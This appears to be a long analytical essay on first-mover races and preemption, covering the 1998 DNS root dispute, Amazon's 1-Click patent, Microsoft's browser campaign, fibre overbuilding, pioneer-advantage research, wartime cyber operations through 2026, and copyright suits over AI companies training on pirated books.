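Network Solutions' business depended on the root, a small file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .uk, and the computers that hold each domain's records. Whoever edits this file decides which domains exist for nearly all internet users. In 1998 thirteen root servers used copies of the file to answer queries. Network Solutions ran the main one, server A, and the other twelve copied the file from it.

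Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had overseen internet names and numbers since the network's early days, under research contracts with the military. He and other engineers planned to create seven new top-level domains and let many companies sell names in them, which would have weakened Network Solutions' monopoly. The US government disliked the plan and was preparing its own. Network Solutions' contract was due to run out in 1998, so everyone involved expected a decision within months on who would control the naming system.

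On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight root servers, asking them to copy the file from his computer instead of server A. They all did. Network Solutions and the operators of the American government's servers stayed with A. The two files were identical, so users noticed nothing, but Postel could now have added new domains that most of the root servers would recognise.

Magaziner heard about the change at a conference in Switzerland and demanded that Postel reverse it. Postel said it had been a test, and within about a week the servers were copying from A again. That may be true, since any transfer of the root would have needed a test. But Postel had not asked the government, which published its own plan two days after his email, so he probably also wanted to show that the engineers could move the root without Washington.

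Postel had most of what he needed to add domains unilaterally, but he did not. If he had, server A and his own computer would have given different answers to the same query, and some addresses would have worked for only some users. That risk gave both sides a strong reason to settle.

The government then handed the job to a private non-profit body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which formed in September 1998. The Commerce Department recognised it in November, a few weeks after Postel's death, but kept the right to approve changes to the root until 2016. ICANN let other companies compete to sell .com names from 1999 and approved seven new top-level domains in 2000. Network Solutions, and later VeriSign, still kept the central .com registry and collected a fee on every name the competitors sold.

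### Patents on ways of doing business

In July 1998 a US federal appeals court held that no special rule excluded methods of doing business from being patented, contrary to what many American lawyers had believed. The case, *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group*, concerned a computer system for pooling the investments of mutual funds. The court also held that a computerised calculation could qualify for a patent if it produced a "useful, concrete and tangible result".

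Applications in the patent office's main category for business methods rose from about 1,300 in the 1998 fiscal year to about 7,800 in 2000. To decide whether each idea was new, examiners searched mainly through older patents. Shops and banks had rarely patented their methods, so examiners often failed to recognize an old practice that had been moved online.

Amazon had applied for its best-known patent in 1997, before the ruling. It covered 1-Click ordering, which lets returning customers buy something with a single click because the shop has already stored their address and card number. The patent office granted the patent on 28 September 1999, and about three weeks later Amazon sued Barnes & Noble, its main rival in books. On 1 December, during the Christmas shopping season, a judge ordered Barnes & Noble to stop using its own one-click system, and the company responded by adding a second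 click.

In February 2001 an appeals court lifted the order because Barnes & Noble had raised serious doubts about whether the patent was valid. By then the order had protected Amazon for more than a year, including two Christmases. Nobody outside the two companies can say how many sales the extra click prevented. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote in March 2000 that most of the company's advantage would keep coming from service, price and selection. He proposed limiting patents like this one to three to five years, but he would not give up Amazon's while other companies kept theirs.

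A weak patent could be useful during a rush, because a court might take longer to examine it than the rush lasted. Supreme Court rulings in 2010 and 2014 made business-method patents much harder to get and defend, long after the companies of the 1990s had succeeded or failed.

### Microsoft and the browser

Microsoft's Windows system ran on most personal computers, but in 1995 the company saw a period in which it could lose that dominance. Programmers wrote software for Windows because many people used it, and that software led more people to buy Windows. Netscape's browser ran on both Windows and rival systems, so if programmers began writing for the browser instead, customers would have less reason to stay with Windows. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned his managers in May 1995 that Netscape wanted to "commoditize the underlying operating system".

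The trial judge later found that at a June 1995 meeting, Microsoft proposed that Netscape leave the Windows browser market to it. Netscape refused. Microsoft then spent more than $100 million a year on its own browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away. It included the browser with Windows and barred computer makers from removing it. When Compaq took the Internet Explorer icon off its machines, Microsoft threatened to cancel its Windows licence. Microsoft also gave America Online, the largest internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer over Netscape.

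Netscape's share of browser use fell from about 80 percent in 1996 to roughly half by mid-1998. AOL agreed to buy the company that November.

The Justice Department and twenty states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company in April 2000 and ordered its break-up in June. A year later a unanimous appeals court upheld his central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It had done so by restricting computer makers, signing exclusive deals with internet providers, and mixing browser and Windows code so that users could not remove the browser. The court did not object to Microsoft giving the browser away. It overturned the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, cancelled the break-up, and ordered a new hearing on whether bundling the browser with Windows was illegal in itself. It also removed Jackson from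 the case because he had talked to reporters about it.

Microsoft argued that nobody had shown that Netscape would have weakened Windows. The court replied that the government didn't have to show this, because otherwise a monopolist could crush young rivals before their strength became clear. A state considering a preventive attack faces the same uncertainty about its rival's future strength, but in Microsoft's case the court made the attacker bear the risk of being wrong.

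The campaign was probably worth it for Microsoft. The government settled in November 2001 for limits on the company's conduct, and in 2003 Microsoft paid AOL $750 million to end a separate suit over Netscape. By then nearly everyone used Internet Explorer, and Windows was as dominant on personal computers as before. Netscape also contributed to its own defeat by falling behind in quality and abandoning an entire version of its browser. As with most of the attacks on nuclear programmes, a dominant power had moved against a rising rival that was still weak, and the legal consequences came only after the rival had lost.

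### Fibre for traffic that never came

Telephone and cable companies made some of the largest bets of the period by investing in optical fibre. Many of them relied on a single figure for the growth of internet traffic, which an April 1998 Commerce Department report said was doubling every hundred days.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later looked for the origin of the figure. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, he notes that the report credited the estimate to UUNET, a large carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom (Odlyzko, 2010). The report's source was a paper by the software firm Inktomi, which in turn credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Three days later, Odlyzko explained in another message that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. Other people repeated this as a figure for traffic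 on the whole internet.

Carriers kept their traffic figures secret, so *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999) estimated American traffic in several independent ways. About 20 million household accounts were each online for about 25 hours a month and downloaded about 5,000 bits a second, which comes to about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so total traffic was probably at least twice that. The paper also used traffic at the public exchange points, where carriers hand traffic to one another. These carried about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and 1,200 in December 1997.

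"The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet," a 1998 paper by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, concluded that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year. Traffic had grown much faster in 1995 and 1996, about a hundredfold over the two years. The Commerce Department relied on an Inktomi paper that used no data from after 1996, so it mistook a short spurt that had already ended for a lasting trend.

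American internet backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996. Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows more than twelvefold in a year. At that rate, the backbones would have carried about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, but they probably carried between 20,000 and 35,000.

Investors could have used public data to discover that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko took the known traffic of late 1994 and doubled it every three months for six years. At that rate, every internet user in the world would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that could receive 28,000 bits a second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

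Odlyzko used a cable between the United States and the Swiss academic network to check some believers' argument that demand was only waiting for more capacity. The link was badly congested at the end of 1998, and the operators tripled its capacity. Traffic rose briefly, then returned to its usual growth trend. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic grew by 88 percent a year, while capacity grew by 165 percent.

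Executives still used the higher figure for traffic growth. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of American fibre could not meet demand for years. Odlyzko thinks this belief also encouraged the wider rush into internet companies, since any price seems worth paying to be first in a market that grows sixteenfold every year.

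The people with the best access to the facts did little to correct a bad estimate, as had happened with Groves's forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Groves had nothing obvious to gain from his forecasts, but WorldCom sold network capacity and its share price depended on growth. Several carriers were building along the same routes, each expecting a large part of the supposed demand, while engineers were learning to send much more data down each strand of fiber. Prices for capacity collapsed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. Later owners bought many of the cables for a fraction of what they had cost to lay.

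Traffic was still doubling every year, and Coffman and Odlyzko correctly expected data to overtake voice on American long-distance networks at about this time. The companies building the networks had overestimated how fast traffic would grow, and that mistake was enough to ruin a company with debts to pay.

### Did getting big fast pay?

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the strategy by comparing companies that followed it with companies that did not. They began with 1,142 business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to one venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002, including many for ventures that never raised money. They removed ventures that never opened or did not depend on the internet, and followed the remaining 788 until 2004.

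By then 48 percent were still offering their service, either alone or under a new owner, far more than the popular memory of the crash suggests. Among companies that had survived through 1999, about 14 percent closed each year, compared with 15 percent for American carmakers in the 1900s and for television makers in the early 1950s.

Neither the amount a company had raised nor venture capital backing made a measurable difference to its chances of survival. This is surprising, because venture capitalists try to pick the better companies and then help to run them. But survival is an imperfect measure of success, because an investor may close a small, steady business that its founder would have been happy to keep running.

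Goldfarb and colleagues therefore also estimated returns for the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million, $2.92 billion in all. Of these, 69 had closed and 17 had produced a payout for investors. Together these 86 lost investors 44.5 percent a year. If the other 52 eventually did as well as the successful 17, which the researchers think is optimistic, the whole group would return 11.1 percent a year. They cite an average of 59 percent for venture investments generally.

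Another study they discuss, by Robert Hendershott, found a better result, with a dollar of venture capital invested in dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all the gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed by 1997. Hendershott attributes this to early investors finding the best opportunities, rather than to each company being first in its market. Investors who arrived in 1999 paid more for the opportunities that remained.

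Goldfarb and colleagues go further and suggest that too few companies entered. Someone with a good idea for a small online business might have given up because a well-funded rival already seemed to dominate the market. The companies that did enter would then have faced less competition, which would explain why so many survived. The survival rate is the only evidence for this argument, and the researchers admit that comparing industries decades apart is difficult.

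### What happens to pioneers

Before the boom began, a better-known study, Golder and Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), had questioned the value of being first. Earlier research had found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets, but much of it relied on surveys of surviving companies, and 52 percent of the businesses in the main survey called themselves pioneers. *Pioneer Advantage* instead used articles and books from the time when each product was new to identify the first company to sell it, whether or not that company survived. The study calculated results for 36 product categories and also tracked early leaders, the companies with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

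| | First to sell | Early leaders | Self-described pioneers in the older survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% | Not counted |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% | About 30% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% | Almost half |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers before Apple or IBM. The figures for early leaders match the older survey so closely that Golder and Tellis suspect many successful latecomers had come to think of themselves as pioneers.

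The table makes waiting look safer than it is. It counts a company as an early leader only if the company has already beaten its rivals, so that column omits every latecomer that entered and failed. The pioneers' results also depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis also measured market share and survival but not profit, and a pioneer that failed after ten good years may still have made enough money to satisfy its owners.

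### When first movers keep their lead

Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed the wider research and found that first movers often do gain market share. Among money market funds, the first to offer a new type averaged 29.2 percent of the market, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent. Higher profits are less certain. One large study found that pioneers earned more than followers for 12 to 14 years and less after that.

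A lead is most likely to last when something stops rivals from copying the product. Patents do this in some industries, but one set of older studies found that imitators could copy a patented product for about 65 percent of the original cost and had copied 60 percent of such products within four years. Rivals took an average of nearly 33 years to follow a major new product at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. Rapid technical change also hurts pioneers, because newcomers can start with the better technology. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes a study of European mobile networks in which the pioneers of second-generation service lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

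Network effects, the favourite argument of the 1990s for moving first, can also hurt the first company in a market. A study of 45 office products and consumer durables found that pioneers generally survived for less time in markets with stronger network effects. Buyers may wait to see which product becomes the standard, and the pioneer can run out of money in the meantime. Network effects were more favourable to large pioneers and to those with radically new or high-technology products.

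Online groceries had few of these protections. Webvan tried to be the first mover in home delivery and built giant automated warehouses in city after city before making money in any of them. But customers could go back to the supermarket at any time, and one household gained little when another signed up. Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001. FreshDirect, which began delivering in New York the following year, worked on its supply chain from a single site and put off expansion, as strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* recounts. Unlike grocery customers, eBay's buyers and sellers wanted to be where the others were, and the company's early lead in American auctions lasted.

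In 2026, Marvin Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He still thinks a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche, since it cannot outspend an established company later. A large company can usually wait for someone else to find out whether the market exists and then follow quickly. Microsoft did this with the browser, though it caught up so fast largely because it already controlled the computers people would use it on.

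## Cyber operations in moments of crisis, 1998–2026

In February 1998 the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, which had closed several sites to UN weapons inspectors. While Marines and a third aircraft carrier headed for the Persian Gulf, somebody broke into at least eleven of the Pentagon's unclassified computer systems. The intruders reached systems that the military needed to move and supply its forces. Part of their trail ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a real cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

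After three weeks, investigators found two sixteen-year-olds in California and an older teenager in Israel who had been guiding them. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre recalls that two kids had put the Pentagon on 24-hour shifts. The National Security Archive (2023), which has published official records of the episode, known as Solar Sunrise, shows that suspecting Iraq had looked reasonable because the timing, the targets and the route all fitted. But the timing was a coincidence, and the route was weak evidence because hackers routinely pass through other people's computers.

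Such a mistake could lead to a preemptive attack on a state that had done nothing. Solar Sunrise also shows why it is hard to tell whether states use crises as cover for hacking. In a crisis, defenders look harder for intruders and are quicker to blame the enemy when they find one. Hacking may therefore seem to cluster around crises partly because people notice more of it then.

### Estonia and Georgia

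In late April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn, and many Russian-speaking residents rioted. For about three weeks, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, newspapers and banks with so much traffic that users could not reach them. The country's largest bank closed its online service for an hour or two and reportedly lost about $1 million. Estonia did not move the memorial back. Its courts convicted one person, a local student, and fined him about $1,600. Many Estonians blamed Moscow, but nobody has proved that the Russian government directed the attacks. The crisis had produced thousands of angry volunteers, and a government that wanted to join in could easily have hidden among them.

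During Russia's five-day war with Georgia in August 2008, attackers hit Georgian government and news sites as Russian troops advanced, and Georgia's central bank told commercial banks to suspend electronic services for about ten days. Only 10 percent of Georgians used the internet, so the attackers could do little to the public. Modern War Institute's *From Georgia to Ukraine* describes their main aims as demoralising the government, distracting it from the fighting and stealing intelligence. Russia would almost certainly have won without the cyberattacks, and nobody has managed to measure whether they helped its army, because the war was too short to separate their effect from that of the conventional fighting.

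### Spying on vaccine research, 2020

The pandemic made vaccine research a target for hackers. In July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused Russian intelligence hackers of trying all year to break into organisations developing vaccines. Days later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign that had recently included looking for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines and treatments. In December the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

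Vaccine data was most valuable before vaccines were widely available, so the spies had a limited time to benefit from stealing it. The three governments did not say what the Russian hackers had taken, and there is no public evidence that stolen data sped up any vaccine. Russia approved its own vaccine in August 2020, before large trials, but its developers had already used the same basic technique in an Ebola vaccine.

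### The patch gap and the Exchange break-ins

The patch gap is the time between the discovery or disclosure of a software flaw and its repair on affected machines. The gap remains after the developer releases a repair, or patch, because owners still have to install it. Attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, so the release puts owners who don't install the patch quickly in more danger.

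Early in 2021 this happened to Microsoft Exchange, a program that hundreds of thousands of organisations use to run their email. Four flaws allowed an attacker to take over a server without a password. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) put together a timeline:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | First known attack |
| 5 January | A security firm, DEVCORE, reports two of the flaws to Microsoft |
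| 2 February | Another firm, Volexity, warns Microsoft that attackers are using them |
| 18 February | Microsoft plans to release a patch on 9 March |
| 26–27 February | Attackers start breaking into servers en masse |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patch a week early |
| 9 March | About 100,000 of 400,000 servers are still unpatched |
| 12 March | About 82,000 are still unpatched |

Unit 42, a security research team, counted 58 days between the first known attack on Microsoft Exchange and the patch. For most of that time, the intruders chose their targets and kept quiet. Then, less than two weeks before the patch, they broke into everything they could find. Schneier's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes the computer scientist Nick Weaver, who thought the intruders either knew or guessed that their methods would soon be useless.

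A made-up example shows why they would change their behaviour. Suppose a quiet attacker can enter ten useful servers a week, while a noisy one can enter 1,000 in one week but makes everyone aware of the flaw. If the flaw would otherwise stay secret for two years, the quiet attacker gets slightly more, about 1,040 servers. If a patch is a week away, the quiet attacker gets only ten. The attacker is then much like Levy's declining state, because it will lose its advantage unless it acts now.

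The attackers may have had inside information. Microsoft investigated how code that DEVCORE had shared with it reached attackers before the patch was released on 2 March. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) found that several hacking groups had the method before that date, so they could not have learned it by studying the patch. Many more groups joined in the day after the release, and one targeted about 650 servers within hours.

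KrebsOnSecurity reported that the attackers had left backdoors, hidden ways to return, at at least 30,000 American organisations. Microsoft said that 92 percent of its customers had the patch by the end of March, according to IET's *UK and allies blame Chinese government for orchestrating Microsoft hack*. But the patch did not remove existing backdoors, and in April the FBI got a court's permission to delete them from hundreds of computers whose owners had not done so. Britain and its allies blamed groups backed by the Chinese state, and nobody outside those groups knows how many of the backdoors they used.

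The Exchange break-ins are the clearest example among these incidents of hackers rushing to act before an opportunity closed. Microsoft's patch schedule set the deadline, and there was no international crisis at the time.

### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat. Ukrainian forces and many customers elsewhere in Europe used the network. A German manufacturer lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia.

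In theory, such an attack could be very useful at the start of a war. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) gives the example of hackers disabling early-warning radar so that an army can approach unseen. The analyst Bateman considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the Viasat attack disrupted communication among Ukrainian front-line troops. He is more confident that ordinary radio jamming gave the Russians an edge in the battle for Kyiv. Russia also launched a large wave of data-deleting attacks, which may have added to the chaos of the first days. He judges that Russian cyber attacks did negligible damage after that.

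The attackers could disable the modems only once, because Viasat then knew about the weakness and began sending out replacements. Ukraine also received its first Starlink satellite terminals within days. Russia appears to have saved its access for when it would be most useful, and gained a short advantage at best.

### The Iran wars

The Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025) concludes that neither Israel nor Iran gained a decisive military advantage from hacking during their twelve-day war in June 2025. Many commentators had expected the two countries, both experienced in hacking, to do each other serious harm online. During the war, a group with links to Israel disrupted Bank Sepah, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The group made the money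 unusable instead of keeping it, so it evidently wanted to send a message. Iran's own government caused far more disruption when it cut the country's internet traffic by 97 percent, saying this would stop Israeli cyber attacks.

Spying was more useful to Iran. Israeli officials said Iranians were breaking into home security cameras in Israel to see what their missiles had hit. The Middle East Institute's *Digital Frontlines* calls the digital arena a critical front for Iran. It lists Iran's aims there as psychological pressure, intelligence, deterring other countries and control at home, none of which would have stopped Israeli aircraft.

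When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, hacking was part of the opening attack. *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* (The Record) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, named US Cyber Command among the "first movers" that disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that he did not explain what Cyber Command had done, so outsiders cannot judge how much it contributed. Israel reportedly also used Iran's surveillance cameras to track Iranian leaders.

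Iran's most damaging known reply came on 11 March, when hackers disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. US officials described it as probably the most significant wartime cyber attack in the country's history, according to The Soufan Center (2026). The Cipher Brief reports that the attack wiped nearly 80,000 computers and noticeably reduced Stryker's quarterly earnings. The number of computers is uncertain because, according to SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, such totals came from Handala, a front for Iranian intelligence that claimed the attack, and Stryker never confirmed them.

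In April American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran had tampered with industrial controllers in the water and energy sectors, sometimes interrupting operations. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Congress in November that most of the disruption had been limited and local. Israel counted about 4,800 hostile incidents in June 2026, three times as many as in June 2025. But The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian cyberattacks on Israel have nearly tripled cyber chief says* reports that the head of Israel's cyber directorate said it had so far fended off attacks on critical infrastructure.

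Iran had good reason not to kill Americans with a cyber attack, since the war was unpopular in the United States and civilian deaths might have increased support for it. Aybars Tuncdogan, writing for the Modern War Institute, observes that this cannot explain Iran's poor results against Israel, which it was already attacking with missiles. He thinks the main reason is that serious cyber attacks need months or years of preparation inside the target's networks. The United States and Israel had done this in Iran, but Iran had apparently done much less of it in Israel, and once the war began its hackers faced defenders who were already alert. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* adds that air strikes and Iran's internet blackout had probably damaged its ability to carry out cyber attacks.

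Threats may have worked a little better than attacks. CEPA's *Cyber Warfare 101* argues that an enemy is more frightening when the limits of its abilities are unknown. Iran tried to exploit this fear in August 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). The war was escalating again by September, so the threat seems to have gained Iran little.

In November 2026, during a war with a country known for hacking, an air traffic control failure, outages at several banks and a fault in the National Security Agency's internal network occurred within days of one another. As in 1998, the obvious suspicion was a foreign attack, but this time the government publicly resisted it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were unrelated and that officials had found no evidence of an attack.

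### Can hacking force an opponent to give way?

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, made the first statistical study of whether cyber attacks change the fighting in a war. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks connected with the war in eastern Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016, and 26,289 violent events on the ground. Each event had to appear in more than one source. They then estimated this model for the most intense nine months of the war:

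Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Yₜ contains four counts for day t: physical attacks by the government, physical attacks by the rebels, and cyber attacks by each side's supporters. The B terms measure how these counts depend on those of the previous p days. Xₜ marks elections, ceasefires and holidays, which might affect all four counts. The remaining terms account for a constant level, a steady trend and chance. A burst of pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks should have led to fewer rebel attacks over the next few days if hacking coerced the rebels, and to more if it provoked them.

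Fighting by one side predicted fighting by the other. After thirty days, government attacks accounted for 12 percent of the variation in rebel attacks, and rebel attacks accounted for 7 percent of the variation in government attacks. Cyber attacks never accounted for more than 2 percent of the variation in either, and the two sides' hackers did not respond to each other. A similar analysis of Syria, with 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 violent events, also found no clear effect of cyber attacks on the fighting.

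These results apply mainly to minor attacks. One group of volunteers, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 76 percent of the cyber attacks in the Ukrainian data, and many of the attacks by this group and others flooded websites, blocked them or took over cameras. Daily totals for a whole country would also miss an attack that helped one army unit for a few hours. However, later and more serious attacks have not clearly been more effective. A 2025 comparison of the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran in Small Wars Journal found that cyber attacks had no meaningful effect on the battlefield.

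In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined almost 200 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014, including some outside wartime, and found that only about one in twenty led to a concession. Most of those that did had damaged something valuable, and the attacker usually applied other kinds of pressure at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the hacking contributed.

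Kostyuk and Zhukov explain why hacking is poorly suited to coercion. Threats work only if the victim knows what is coming and believes that giving in will prevent it. But a hacker who describes the planned attack helps the victim fix the vulnerability it would exploit. A state that denies responsibility also cannot credibly promise to stop, which is a version of Fearon's commitment problem. And because victims can often repair the damage within days, they may prefer to wait.

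Much the same features may keep cyber attacks from escalating. In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same harm. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, and US forces reportedly carried out a cyber attack instead. Such cases suggest that hacking can sometimes give leaders a milder option. But during Solar Sunrise the danger came from a mistake about who was attacking, and surveys that name the attacker cannot measure that risk.

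### Gains outside crises

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think researchers are wrong to look for concessions. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they argue that states are always in contact through shared networks and always have new flaws to exploit, so they can take what they want without needing to threaten anyone. They do this through a series of faits accomplis, each too small to seem worth a war, which may add up over years to a real shift in power. On this view, a crisis is a fairly bad time to hack, because the victim is paying attention.

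Cyber operations can benefit a state without forcing an opponent to concede anything. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. SentinelOne describes hackers linked to Iranian intelligence who were active inside an American bank and an airport from early February 2026, before the first strikes of that year's war. It warns against assuming that they were preparing for war. An intruder who comes to spy may later be able to do damage, and access is valuable partly because the intruder does not have to choose between the two in advance.

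Kostyuk and Zhukov's interviews also fit this theory. Some experts told them that Russia had good access to Ukrainian networks and avoided using that access for sabotage because it did not want to lose valuable intelligence. Cyber operations could therefore fail at coercion and succeed at quiet exploitation, perhaps for the same reason.

The theories disagree about how much hacking matters to the balance of power, and better data could test this. The most useful data would be the dates when intruders first got in. Researchers usually have the dates of discovery instead, which are bound to cluster in crises. If first entries also rise sharply when a crisis begins, states are probably using crises as opportunities. If they continue at about the same rate, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett are probably right about where the activity occurs, though not necessarily about its value.

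To test the value of stolen information, researchers could compare companies that lost designs to foreign hackers with similar companies that did not, and see whether foreign competitors caught up faster with the first group. They could also check whether an intruder's country does worse after a victim expels a long-standing intruder. If it does just as well, the stolen information was probably worth little. Without tests like these, the theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say the gains are too gradual to see.

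Showing that cyber operations can coerce governments requires records of private demands and of how the target's leaders responded, since a government that gives in to a secret threat has strong reason to hide it. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* raises the question of whether cyber attacks mainly help with a first strike or can remain effective later in a war. Records of when Iranian radar and communications failed in 2026, and how soon they recovered, could help answer that question, but neither Washington nor Tehran has much reason to publish them.

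## How companies have used the AI boom, 2022–2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by most estimates it had 100 million users about two months later. It runs on a large language model, software that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to write more. Any company that wanted to compete needed text to train on, chips, electricity, and people who knew how to train a model. No court had decided whether companies could train on other people's books, and nobody knew how much computing customers would eventually pay for. Many companies went ahead before these questions were settled, as they had in the 1990s, but this time the biggest spenders were established firms with huge profits.

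### Books first, permission later

American copyright law allows some copying without permission, known as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Until 2025 no American court had applied these factors to the training of generative AI, which produces new text or images.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, and the company started collecting pirated books almost immediately. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a cofounder downloaded 196,640 of them that January or February and at least five million copies from a pirate library in June. The company took at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022. It could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted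 to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books but kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and discard the paper.

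Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on their books was fair use because it used them for such a different purpose. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in favour of Meta, the owner of Facebook. But he opens his ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), by saying that such copying will be illegal in most cases. The ruling affects only the thirteen authors who sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate sites. They argued that Llama could reproduce pieces of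 their work and that Meta had cost them licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. He thought they might have won by showing that Llama would flood the market with competing books, but they offered no evidence of this.

The two judges disagreed about whether a flood of competing books should matter. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Copyright law does not prevent such teaching, though it also produces competitors. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. If higher courts agree with Chhabria, much of the industry's past training could prove unlawful, especially training on books that readers can easily replace with similar ones, such as romance novels.

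Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The legal minimum is normally $750 per work, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000, so Anthropic paid four times the minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. Some authors called the sum too small, and others opted out and are still suing.

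Anthropic paid $3,000 a copy to settle over pirated books that cost a few dollars second-hand, but it paid when it had far more money. In May 2021 it raised $124 million, less than a tenth of the eventual settlement. In September 2025, the month of the settlement, it announced $13 billion of new investment at a valuation of $183 billion. A start-up that expects to end up either rich or bankrupt has a reason to put off a legal bill, since it will have to pay only if it can afford to. Outsiders cannot tell how much the pirated books improved Claude, and Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic had resisted putting on record which copies it trained on.

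Anthropic's main defence is that it won on training. Supporters of the AI companies also argued that losing such cases would stop the technology. Chhabria called this suggestion "ridiculous" and reasoned that if companies needed the books, they would find a way to pay. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and it had once discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. Licensing would have been slow, however, because individual authors usually held the training rights and no organisation could license them all together. That delay would be a serious problem only for a company that believed it had no time to wait.

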